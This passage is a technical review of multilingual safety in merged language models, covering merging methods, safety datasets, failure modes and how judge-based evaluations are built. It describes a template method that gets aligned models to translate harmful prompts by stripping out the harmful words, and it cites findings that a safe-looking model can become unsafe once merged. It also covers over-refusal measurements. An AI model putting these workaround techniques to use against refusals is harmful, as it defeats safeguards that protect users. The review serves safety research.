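A single model trained on all languages together is more expensive to update than one merged from separately trained languages. Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the costs at the software company Qualtrics in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, using add-ons to Llama 3.1 8B in five languages. The first version cost $107 with merging and $113 with combined training. Updating or adding one language cost $32 with merging and $120 with full retraining. In a larger project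 on the company's own data, an update cost $645 with merging instead of $1,717.

Dmonte and colleagues did not test safety. When they retrained the English part of one merged model, its scores also changed in the other four languages, mostly for the better. Refusals could also change in languages that were not retrained, so each new merge needs a safety test in every language the model supports. The paper's figures cover only training, and these tests could cancel out much of the saving.

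Access to data and models may determine which method a developer can use, before cost becomes a factor. Retraining with safety examples requires the original language data, which the makers of many open models have not released, while merging requires only the weights of compatible models. But a developer who is about to train a new language expert and already has the safety data can try mixing at almost no extra cost.

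Developers can also use merging to choose which datasets to mix. *Merge to Mix* (2025) describes merging models trained on separate datasets to find the best combination, then training one model on that combination. This nearly always worked better than using all the datasets or picking the most similar ones. It might help developers decide which safety datasets to add to a language expert's training. The merged models are only a rough guide, though, since in the image tests they often did better than models trained on the same data together.

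### More safety data beyond English

Merging became attractive partly because safety data was scarce outside English. Two projects from 2026 have made much more of this data available, and both tested their data by training models on it directly.

The first is RefusEU, the dataset Krasnodębska and colleagues used for their European results. It covers English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, with 2,889 training examples in each. Language models wrote the harmful prompts directly in each language, along with a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt for use in DPO. The team checked 1,200 of the refusals by hand and found them all safe and valid.

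For the two Llama models whose refusals the team trained back in, the table gives the average unsafe rates over the twelve languages:

| DPO training data | Llama with 8 billion weights | Llama with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve languages | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Six widely spoken languages | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% |

Training in all twelve languages gave the lowest rate for the larger model but the highest of the four for the smaller one, although the paper says it gave the lowest for both.

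Results from training the smaller model on one language at a time are encouraging for anyone who has only English safety data. In seven of the eleven other languages, English training led to a lower unsafe rate than the same amount of training in the language itself. Even in Latvian, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. But English training also made the model much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. RefusEU contains no harmless prompts, so a model trained on it alone gets no examples of prompts it should answer.

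The second project covers many more languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found a way around a practical obstacle, which is that well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Their method removes the harmful words first:

1. **Make a template.** A language model replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance.
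2. **Translate it.** The remaining text is harmless, so the model has less reason to refuse.
3. **Fill the blanks.** The model adds harmful words in the target language, sometimes with local groups or events. It also makes a harmless version of the same sentence.

Other models check the results at several stages. The team used 2,500 English prompts to produce more than a million in 44 languages for training and testing. They built a separate test set in 60 languages from 200 other prompts. Experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some requests labeled harmless may deserve a refusal.

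Neuwinger and colleagues mixed this data with general instructions for SFT, and then used DPO. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Shin and Hwang used, show both the promise and the cost:

| Measure | Original | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, 60-language test | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused, same test | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
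| MMLU (general exam) | 72.0 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

Safety improved almost as much in languages without training data. DPO also removed most of the over-refusal that SFT had caused, although Llama still refused far more prompts on OR-Bench than before. The test prompts came from the same template method as the training data, which probably made the gains look larger. On an independent set of harmful prompts, the unsafe rate fell only from 0.8% to 0.5%, because it was already low.

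The loss of about 15 points in mathematics is a serious drawback, and Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instructions contributed to it. Merging might reduce this loss. A developer could train a safety expert on the template data in many languages, including harmless prompts, and merge it with a language expert at a strength that keeps both refusals and mathematics performance acceptable. This would also allow a fair comparison between mixing and merging, with the same safety data for both methods and several settings for each.

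## When merging makes a model less safe

Most of the merges described so far made a language expert safer. But a merged model can also answer more harmful requests than one of its parents (the models that went into it), or more than both. This can happen for several reasons, and the remedy for one may not help with another.

### An unsafe parent

Merging can pass on bad behaviour along with skills. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that a poorly aligned parent could make the merged model unsafe. Aakanksha and colleagues, citing that work, write that misalignment "transfers trivially" in a merge.

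When the aim is to repair a language expert, one parent is usually unsafe from the start. How much of its behaviour survives depends heavily on the merging method, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, found with English models. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a maths model, a code model, or both. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, the unsafe rate was 21.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 42.0% for the maths model and 61.3% for the code model. The table gives the rates after merging:

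| Merging method | With the maths model | With the code model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 26.5% | 38.0% | 32.0% |
| TIES | 35.8% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 33.0% | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| Model Stock | 36.0% | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| LED-Merging | 21.0% | 14.8% | 20.8% |

Apart from LED-Merging, the team's own method, the only merge safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone was Model Stock, a form of averaging, with the code model. Model Stock gave a much worse result with the maths model, even though the maths model was safer than the code model. A parent model's unsafe rate therefore does not reliably predict the merged model's.

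A merged model can also have a higher unsafe rate than either of its parents. In the same study, Mistral-7B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 54.8% and a maths version of Mistral had 46.0%. Merging them with TIES gave 62.0%, and merging them with Model Breadcrumbs gave 63.8%.

Other merges with a less safe parent have gone well. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found that simple interpolation with an aligned model made medical and financial expert models safer and kept them useful. Farn and colleagues had similar success with their medical Llama.

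A developer can check whether a parent is the source of unsafe behaviour by giving each parent the same harmful prompts in the target language before merging. If the language expert does badly and the merged model does about as badly, the merge has kept too much of the expert's behaviour. The developer can then reduce the expert's weight, or repair the expert with a safety vector before merging again. For merging methods that use data to choose how much each parent contributes, Hammoud and colleagues propose generating synthetic examples of both safe behaviour and the experts' skills, and optimising for both. With a Korean expert, some of the safety examples would probably have to be in Korean, or the method might optimise only for English refusals.

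Testing the parent models is not enough if one comes from an untrusted source. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that a model can look safe alone and become unsafe once merged.

### Too small a share of the safety-trained model

Merging can also weaken safety when only one parent has had safety training, because averaging the two models shrinks the changes that training made. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured this effect in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They merged chat models, which tend to be overconfident, with the pretrained versions of the same models to try to make the chat models' confidence better match their accuracy.

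They raised the chat model's share in steps of 10 percentage points, mainly using SLERP, and tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on ToxiGen, where higher scores are safer. The table shows some of the steps, with two measures of Gemma's general ability:

| Share of the chat model | ToxiGen, Gemma | Instruction following, Gemma | MMLU-Pro (general exam), Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 60.3 |
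| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 58.5 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 58.0 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 82.8 |

Replacing 10% of the chat model lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two thirds of the gain from post-training. Instruction following fell by a point, and the exam score rose. A developer who checked only general ability would have thought the merge improved the model. Hu and colleagues suggest an equal mix as a good default for accuracy and confidence, but at that setting Gemma scored no better on ToxiGen than the pretrained model.

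They argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the pretrained model, and that no merged model is less safe than that one. Their table does not fully support the second claim. All nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges also scored higher than both parents on a test of hazardous knowledge, by at least 0.8 points. These differences are small, but the comparison with the pretrained model is of little use to a developer about to release an assistant, who would otherwise release the chat model. The merged models did much worse than the chat model.

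Gemma scored 43.2 at every step from 0% to 30%, which suggests that these models were giving the same answer to nearly every item. The drop near the chat model may therefore exaggerate a small change, and ToxiGen may have missed changes elsewhere. ToxiGen also does not test refusals, so it is unknown whether they would fall just as suddenly.

Zamir and colleagues got better results with the same 12-billion-weight Gemma chat model. Their merged Chichewa and Māori models contained only 40% of it but scored 86.5 on ToxiGen in English, whereas the 40% merge by Hu and colleagues scored 43.3. The most likely reason is that the Chichewa and Māori experts had already had extensive SFT before merging, while the pretrained Gemma in the other merge had never learned to follow instructions. The Chinese experiments fit this explanation, since half a chat vector was enough only for a model with its own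 SFT.

Dilution is the likely cause if safety scores fall, steadily or suddenly, as the safety-trained model's share of the merge falls. Giving the language expert SFT before merging may help. Another option is task arithmetic, which can add the whole safety or chat vector without reducing the language vector. But adding a vector at more than full strength is risky. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the difference between the pretrained and chat models by 1.1, the model scored 75.4% on instruction following and 55.1% on hard mathematics problems. When they multiplied it by 2, those scores fell to 10.3% and 0.6%.

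### An average that hides one language

A merge can look safe on average and still do badly in one language. The comparison of merging and mixing by Aakanksha and colleagues contains several examples. The paper's discussion mentions a few of them, and its appendix gives the exact figures for every language. The figures below are changes in harmful answers from the starting model, so a larger reduction is better:

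| Language | SFT: mixture | SFT: SLERP | SFT: TIES | DPO: mixture | DPO: linear merge | DPO: TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −69.1% | −64.4% | −57.5% | −68.8% | −33.4% | −59.7% |
| Hindi | −47.3% | −65.1% | −45.7% | −42.7% | −46.7% | −61.5% |
| Arabic | −57.2% | −55.7% | −46.0% | −57.9% | −55.0% | −69.4% |
| French | −51.4% | −56.4% | −42.4% | −42.2% | −50.0% | −58.2% |
| Spanish | −53.5% | −51.4% | −33.1% | −54.9% | −45.3% | −66.2% |
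| Russian | −58.1% | −56.1% | −46.7% | −58.1% | −61.1% | −75.5% |

TIES with SFT did worse than the mixture in every language, and the gap was by far the largest in Spanish. For every 100 harmful Spanish answers from the starting model, about 67 remained after the merge, compared with 47 after training on the mixture. The parent trained only on general data cut harmful Spanish answers by 32.3%, and the parent trained only on safety data cut them by 70.7%. The merged model cut them by 33.1%, so merging lost nearly all of the safety parent's extra benefit.

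Judged only on general quality, the same TIES merge would have looked like a success in Spanish. It won 80.5% of its comparisons with the starting model, 12 points more than the mixture did. This was its highest win rate in any of the six languages.

SLERP with SFT was slightly safer than the mixture on average, but it was safer only in Hindi and French and less safe in the other four languages. Without Hindi, its average reduction in harmful answers was 56.8%, compared with 57.9% for the mixture. SLERP's reduction in Hindi was unusually large, exceeding even the safety-only model's 51.4%.

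The worst loss of safety was in English, where the linear merge with DPO left 67 of every 100 harmful answers in place, more than twice as many as the mixture. Its two parents had left 41 and 24. SLERP and DARE-TIES with DPO were also less safe in English than both their parents, by smaller margins. Someone who merged these models to protect Hindi speakers and tested only in Hindi would have missed these losses.

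The paper's discussion and table give different sizes for some of these gaps. For example, the discussion gives the increase in harm for Spanish with TIES as around 16%, while the table shows a gap of 20.4 points. The percentages are relative to each language's starting model, so they do not show which language ended up with the highest unsafe rate.

It is hard to say why one language gained and another lost, partly because the merging methods differed in more than their formulas. In every merge except the linear one, Aakanksha and colleagues gradually changed each parent's share from one end of the model to the other. A setting that suited the layers used for Hindi may have been wrong for Spanish.

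A developer can guard against this by setting a maximum unsafe rate for each language and rejecting any merge that exceeds one of these limits, even if its average rate is low. Finding a better merge may be difficult because all the languages share the same weights, so changing the merge ratio to fix one language also affects the others. If no ratio works for every language, the developer can keep separate merged models for different languages or give the merged model extra safety training in the language that exceeds its limit.

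### When English safety training does not reach a language

Sometimes the merge works as intended, but the safety expert itself does little to improve safety in the target language. In Swahili, Shin and Hwang's English safety expert cut Llama's unsafe rate from 55.9% to 33.4% but raised Qwen3's from 72.9% to 75.8%, so merging it into Qwen3 was unlikely to help. Two studies of how models represent harm may explain this, although neither tested merged models.

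Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They calculated the English refusal direction, r_en, from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, much as Abu Shairah and colleagues did. They did the same in each African language to get r_lang, then measured how much of the English direction it contained:

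retained share = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the African language moved the model's activations as far along the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts did. For Swahili, the share was 27% in Llama, −1% in Qwen2.5 and −7% in Mistral. It was below 10% in nearly all the other combinations of model and language. Replacing literal translations with prompts that native speakers had adapted to the local culture left Llama's share for Swahili almost unchanged, at 28%.

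This matches the difference between Llama and Qwen in Swahili. If Qwen3 resembles Qwen2.5 in this respect, a harmful Swahili request may never trigger the refusals that English training strengthened. The model may still understand the request. Oppong and colleagues give an example in which Mistral complied with a harmful request and replied in correct Swahili.

However, the retained share did not predict refusals well across languages. Hausa had some of the lowest shares, but the models gave standard refusal sentences an average probability of 3.6% in Hausa and only 0.2% in Swahili. The study is also observational, so it cannot show that a weak link to the English direction causes unsafe answers.

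*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested cause and effect more directly by adding the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations while it answered harmful prompts. In Belarusian, the share of prompts the model complied with fell from 24% to 1%. The effect was also large in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model still complied with 41% and 43% of the prompts, down from about 90% in both languages.

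Ivanova also found that the English refusal direction, taken from layer 30, was most similar to the Bashkir directions from around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik directions from around layers 20 to 25. If this also holds in other models, a layer swap chosen with English prompts could keep the wrong layers for some languages. Her study covers only one model and does not include Swahili.

A developer can check for this problem before merging by testing the safety expert alone in the target language. If it is no safer in that language than the base model, changing the merging formula is unlikely to help much. Adding safety examples in the target language is more promising, and methods such as the translated templates of Neuwinger and colleagues now make these examples easier to produce. More training in the language before the safety training might also help, if it makes the model handle Swahili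 more like English.

### Protecting safety-relevant weights

Some merging methods try to prevent these losses by identifying the weights that matter for safety and shielding them from the other parent's changes. Djuhera and colleagues do this for whole layers, blending in a safety model only where tuning has moved away from safe behaviour. LED-Merging, the method with the lowest unsafe rates in the comparison of Llama merges, works on individual weights. Ma and colleagues argue that methods such as TIES fail because they judge a weight's importance by how much it changed, and because changes for safety and for other skills collide. The name stands for the method's three steps, "location, election and disjoint":

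1. **Locate.** Run example questions and answers for each task through the expert and the base model. Score every weight w by the average of |w · ∂L/∂w|, where L is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
2. **Elect.** For each task, keep only the weights that score highly in both the expert and the base model.
3. **Separate.** If the same weight is on the lists of two or more tasks, remove it from all of them.

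The merged model then gets each expert's changes only for the weights left on that expert's list:

θ_new = θ_base + λ_L(m_L ⊙ τ_L) + λ_S(m_S ⊙ τ_S)

Here m is a list of ones and zeros, with ones marking the chosen weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose the language vector is (0.4, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1) and the safety vector is (−0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0.0), as in the earlier comparison of merging formulas. If the first two steps choose weights 1 and 2 for language and weights 2 and 3 for safety, the third step removes weight 2 from both lists. With both factors set to 1, the merged change is (0.4, 0, 0.5, 0).

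Weight 2 therefore returns to its value in the base model, even though fine-tuning lowered it in both experts. Such a loss matters little if the tasks share few important weights, but Li, Su and colleagues found that many of the neurons involved in safety also mattered for ordinary instructions. The effect of the loss also depends on the base model, because the weight's original value reflects some safety training if the base is a chat model, but none if it is a raw pretrained model.

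The paper's formula for the third step also seems to contain a mistake. It covers only groups smaller than the full set of models, so it removes nothing when there are two models. Anyone merging one language expert with one safety expert should check whether the code does the same.

When LED-Merging combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the code model, the merged model's unsafe rate on HarmBench was 14.8%, lower than either parent's. The merged model also solved 47.2% of one set of programming problems, compared with 33.6% for the code model alone. Model Stock, which doesn't search for safety weights, did nearly as well, with an unsafe rate of 17.3% and 47.0% of the problems solved.

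The results in mathematics were much worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the maths model solved 81.1% and 79.0% of a set of school problems, but their LED merge solved only 49.9%. The other methods also lost a lot, and the best reached 59.7%. According to the abstract, LED-Merging preserves 95% of performance and scores 52.4% in maths, but that is only 66% of the maths model's score, as the paper reports later.

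On Mistral, LED-Merging cut the unsafe rate to 16.0%, compared with 54.8% and 46.0% for the two parent models. But the merged model solved only 50.3% of the school maths problems, almost the same as Mistral-7B-Instruct alone, while the maths model solved 75.4%. On harder problems, the merged model kept about a quarter of the maths model's advantage. A language merge with the same outcome would refuse harmful requests well but lose most of the Korean or Swahili it was supposed to keep.

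All six benchmarks that Ma and colleagues list are in English. Two contain harmful prompts, two test mathematics and two test programming, so none measures over-refusal. Djuhera and colleagues also tuned and tested their models on English tasks. To use LED-Merging on a language expert, a developer would need example texts in the target language to locate the language weights. They would also have to choose between English and translated refusals to locate the safety weights. English refusals are easier to find, but using them might protect the wrong weights, since the sets of safety neurons overlap less between English and low-resource languages.

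## Testing a merged model in the target language

A merged model needs its own safety tests, because neither its parents' results nor its own results in English reliably predict how it will behave in the target language. A full test has seven steps:

1. Set limits in advance for unsafe answers, over-refusal and lost language ability.
2. Run every test on the merged model, the base model, both experts and a model trained on mixed data, using the same settings.
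3. Give them harmful prompts in the target language, in English and in a language that none of the tuning covered.
4. Sort the answers into safe, harmful, and incoherent or off-topic, and record the language of each.
5. Have speakers of the target language check a sample of the judge model's labels.
6. Give the models harmless prompts in the target language, including some that sound dangerous.
7. Test reading, reasoning and free writing in the target language.

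Comparing the merged model with the language expert measures how much safety the merge restored, and comparing it with the base model shows whether users are better off than before any tuning. If the safety expert alone is as safe as the merged model and writes the language as well, the language expert adds nothing. If the mixed-data model matches the merged model on both, merging was unnecessary.

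Testing a model in languages it was not tuned on can reveal side effects that tests in the tuned languages would miss. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned three chat models on about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, paired with answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. In Swahili and Javanese, which were not among the ten, Llama 3 became slightly safer and Qwen3 became less safe.

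### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

Many safety tests sort answers only into safe and unsafe, which can hide other failures. Cohere Labs' 2026 community report *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mixed two languages in one sentence. About 30% of the answers were "confused", meaning the model answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise, or made no sense. On a two-way test, the model would have scored 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the prompts.

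A model that avoids unsafe answers because it doesn't understand the prompts can lose that protection as tuning improves its command of the language. Zhang and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-8B, which gave invalid answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail before their tuning. Afterwards, the invalid share fell by about 10 percentage points and the unsafe share rose by a similar amount.

They used the three labels that Deng and colleagues had introduced with MultiJail, where "invalid" covers unnatural or irrelevant answers. Two judge models labelled the same Swahili answers from Llama 3 8B:

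| Judge | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 129 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 111 | 133 | 71 |

The judges nearly agree on the unsafe rate, at 41% and 42%, but differ over which of the other answers made sense. GPT-4o rated only 28% of the answers safe, but counting invalid answers as safe would raise that figure to 59%. A study should therefore report safe, unsafe and invalid answers separately.

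The 87% figure also casts doubt on the Swahili results for Qwen3 in the layer-swapping study. Shin and Hwang's judges could only label answers safe or unsafe, and one judge rated 72.9% of the original Qwen3 8B's answers unsafe while the other rated 27.2% unsafe. If most of the model's Swahili answers made no sense, both figures may largely reflect how each judge labels nonsense. Merging could then have failed to help because the model's Swahili was too poor for it to refuse coherently.

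Each answer also needs a separate label for its language, because a safety label alone can miss a switch into English. When models with the chat vector refused Chinese prompts in English, those refusals counted as safe. The Chichewa and Māori merges were tested only in English, so their tests could not have revealed such a switch. An automatic language detector can label most answers, and a person can check those that are short or mix languages.

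### Why the judge matters

Gemma 3 27B labeled 58.5% of the Llama Swahili expert's answers unsafe (about 184 of 315), while Qwen3Guard labeled 17.8% of the same answers unsafe (about 56). The two judges therefore disagreed on at least 128 answers. One of them was wrong in each case, so their error rates add up to at least 41%.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tested the original Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail with a third judge, GPT-4o, and reported an unsafe rate of 37.8% in Swahili. Shin and Hwang's judges put it at 55.9% and 14.7%. Differences in how the two teams generated the answers may explain part of the gap.

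Shin and Hwang compared their judges with human labels on 50 randomly chosen prompts per language:

| Language | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 88% | 100% |
| Bengali | 80% | 86% |
| Telugu | 76% | 86% |
| Swahili | 64% | 70% |

GPT-5 translated all the answers into Korean, and the annotators labelled the translations without seeing the original Swahili. A translator can turn broken Swahili into fluent Korean or lose a negation. The annotators also had no label for an incoherent answer.

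The samples are also small. For a share p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 50, the margin is about 13 points, so Qwen3Guard's true agreement in Swahili could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. It matched the human labels on only three more answers than Gemma did, and the sample is too small to show which judge is better in Swahili. In Korean, Qwen3Guard matched all 50 human labels, though its true agreement could still plausibly be as low as about 93%. Gemma missed six of those labels. If the two judges were equally good, all six disagreements would favour the same judge only about 3% of the time, so Qwen3Guard is probably the better judge in Korean.

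Overall agreement does not tell us whether a judge makes a model look too safe or too dangerous. Suppose a judge catches a share s of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. If it reports an unsafe rate r, the true rate is

t = (r − f)/(s − f)

If the reported rate of unsafe answers is 17.8%, and the judge catches half of the unsafe answers and never flags a safe one, the true rate is 35.6%. If the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, the true rate is about 9.8%. These error rates are invented, but a developer can measure the real ones by having people label a sample. Correcting the reported rates this way works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on every model being compared, which could stop being true if a merge changes how fluent the answers are.

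An LLM judge's high agreement with people can also be misleading when most answers are safe. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time but catches no unsafe answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found such inflated agreement and recommends a measure that corrects for chance. One such measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

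Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, had bilingual annotators check 3,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages, including Telugu. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (kappa was about 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.67 between annotators), so clearer instructions for the annotators might help more than a better judge.

Such checks are often missing or too coarse. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that use reliability figures from English or report a single figure for all languages, which can hide poor reliability in a particular language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the judges agreed with people on more than 85% of answers in most languages, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo.

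Similar totals don't show that GPT-4o and people agree on individual answers. Out of 300 answers, people labelled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a 4.6% discrepancy. The two could have disagreed on far more than 14 answers, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

A guard model needs such a check even in languages it is listed as supporting. Qwen3Guard reports coverage of 119 languages, but Sabadin and colleagues note that multilingual training data for guard models come largely from machine translation of English. A practical minimum would be 200 answers per language, labelled by people who read the original text. If the judge agrees with 90% of their labels, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison and enough harmful ones to measure how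 many the judge misses.

### Which published differences survive

With MultiJail's 315 prompts per language, the margin on one unsafe rate is about 5.5 points when the rate is near 50%, and 3.3 points when it is near 10%. A comparison between two models has more uncertainty:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

On Llama in Korean, Gemma's unsafe rate fell from 57.9% for the language expert to 12.8% after automatic layer choice. The difference is 45.1 points and the margin is 6.6, so luck with the prompts cannot explain it. The next table applies this calculation to all four languages and keeps only the differences that exceed the margin in the same direction under both judges:

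| Automatic layer choice compared with | On Llama 3.1 8B | On Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language expert | Safer in Korean, Bengali and Telugu | Safer in Korean |
| Fixed swap | Safer in Korean | No clear difference |
| Mixed-data model | Safer in Korean and Telugu | Safer in Korean and Bengali |
| Safety expert | Less safe in Bengali | No clear difference |

There is good evidence in several cases that swapping repairs a language expert, but none of these cases is in Swahili. The evidence that automatic choice beats a fixed split is limited to Korean on Llama. In Swahili on Llama, the fixed split was safer by 8.0 points in Gemma's ratings, just above the margin of 7.7, but automatic choice was slightly safer in Qwen3Guard's.

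These calculations treat the two sets of answers as independent. Because both models answered the same prompts, a paired test, which uses only the prompts where the two answers got different labels, could usually detect smaller differences. That test requires the label for every prompt, so researchers should publish those labels along with the averages. However, the table is based on 32 comparisons, so one or two could have passed the test by chance.

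The same caution applies to language ability. On the MGSM mathematics problems, the module version beat the Korean expert by 4.4 points, or 11 problems out of 250, which is within the margin of error of almost 9 points.

Smaller tests support only coarse conclusions. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages and found no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other five. The gap between English and the rest is convincing if the judge is sound, which nobody checked. The rates in those five languages range from 6.7% to 10.7%, a difference of three answers, too small to show which language is least safe. With only 75 prompts, the true rate in English could also be nearly 5%.

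A model's unsafe rate also varies between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 four times with different random seeds, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%. A developer comparing two merging methods should ideally repeat the comparison with newly trained experts.

Solving the first formula for n gives the number of prompts a test needs: n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin². Measuring an unsafe rate of about 30% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 900 prompts, almost three times as many as MultiJail has.

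### Harms that translated prompts miss

MultiJail's prompts were first written in English, so a translated version tests for the harms that English-speaking authors thought of. A Telugu version can test whether a model explains how to hide a weapon, but it is unlikely to include a rumour about a local caste or advice to treat a serious illness with a traditional remedy. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* adds that a harmful request can change meaning in translation.

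IndicSafe is the most useful current benchmark for Telugu. It has 500 prompts in each of its 12 languages, on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Of the 500, 330 are harmful, 125 harmless and 45 deliberately ambiguous. Researchers who knew the region wrote them in English, and native speakers translated them for meaning instead of word for word. One prompt is about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that the judge labelled answers to it unsafe in English and Hindi, but safe or ambiguous in Telugu, Odia and Punjabi.

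The researchers' main result is that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in every language, which they take as a sign that safety varies greatly between languages. But some of that variation must come from the judge. If it labelled 90% of answers correctly and its errors were independent, even a perfectly consistent model would get the same label in all 12 languages only about 28% of the time.

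Other benchmarks cover different regions:

- IndoSafety, which Aziz and colleagues describe, covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It includes regional separatism, religious tensions and supernatural claims.
- *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) defines 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws. It separately tests whether a model notices cultural sensitivities in everyday requests.
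- Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, provide 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian. They use the standard language, so slang and dialects are still missing.
- *TukaBench* (2026) tests African languages and counts off-target answers separately from refusals and harmful answers.

A test can mislead even when native speakers write the prompts. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote prompts in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only about 35% to 55% of them, compared with about 90% in English. But the English prompts were blunt requests, while the others used stories, royal figures or folklore, so the gap combines the effects of language and disguise. With only 14 prompts per language, a refusal rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 points. The program that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as "I can't",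 so it could miss a refusal in Yoruba.

A developer needs both translated and local prompts. Translated prompts are better for comparing languages because they keep the request the same, while local prompts are better for finding harms that matter to the people who will use the model. For a fair comparison, local prompts should also have English versions with the same story and level of detail.

### Harmless requests and language ability

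A model that refused everything would have a perfect unsafe rate, so the test must also measure over-refusal. *Who Bridges Safety?* is a good example for merging studies to follow. Its method is not a merge. It trains fewer than 1% of a model's weights, chosen because they carry refusals in several languages, and it lowered Llama 3.1's average unsafe rate on MultiJail from 34.9% to 4.6% over five languages. Miao and colleagues then checked how often each model refused the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous, and the questions in MMMLU, the multilingual exam:

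| Model | XSTest, before → after | MMMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% → 0.4% | 0.08% → 0.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% → 4.0% | 0% → 0.56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 5.6% | 0.24% → 0.24% |

They conclude that refusals stayed low and close to the original models' rates. This is fair for Gemma and Llama, but Qwen3 went from refusing 4 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest to refusing 14. That increase of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3, so it is probably real, though small in practice.

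A merging study should publish the same kind of table for every model it compares, and add harmless prompts that sound dangerous in the target language. XSTest is in English, and ordinary exam questions rarely trigger refusals. An English test is not enough. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the models tested refused 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless English prompts, but refused more in the Indic language in all 20 comparisons. Hints that the conversation was a test also made refusals of some harmless prompts more likely in those languages, so test prompts should look like ordinary use.

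Over-refusal tests need the same three labels as tests with harmful prompts. In *TukaBench*, models refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, with no clear gap between English and the African languages. But off-target answers were more common in the African languages. Counting these answers as refusals would have attributed them to safety training, when the cause may be poor comprehension.

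Automatic refusal counting also needs to be adapted to the target language. The original detector for OR-Bench works only in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) extended it to French and German with phrases taken from models' refusals in those languages rather than translated from English. A Telugu test could do the same, starting with refusals that Telugu speakers identified by hand.

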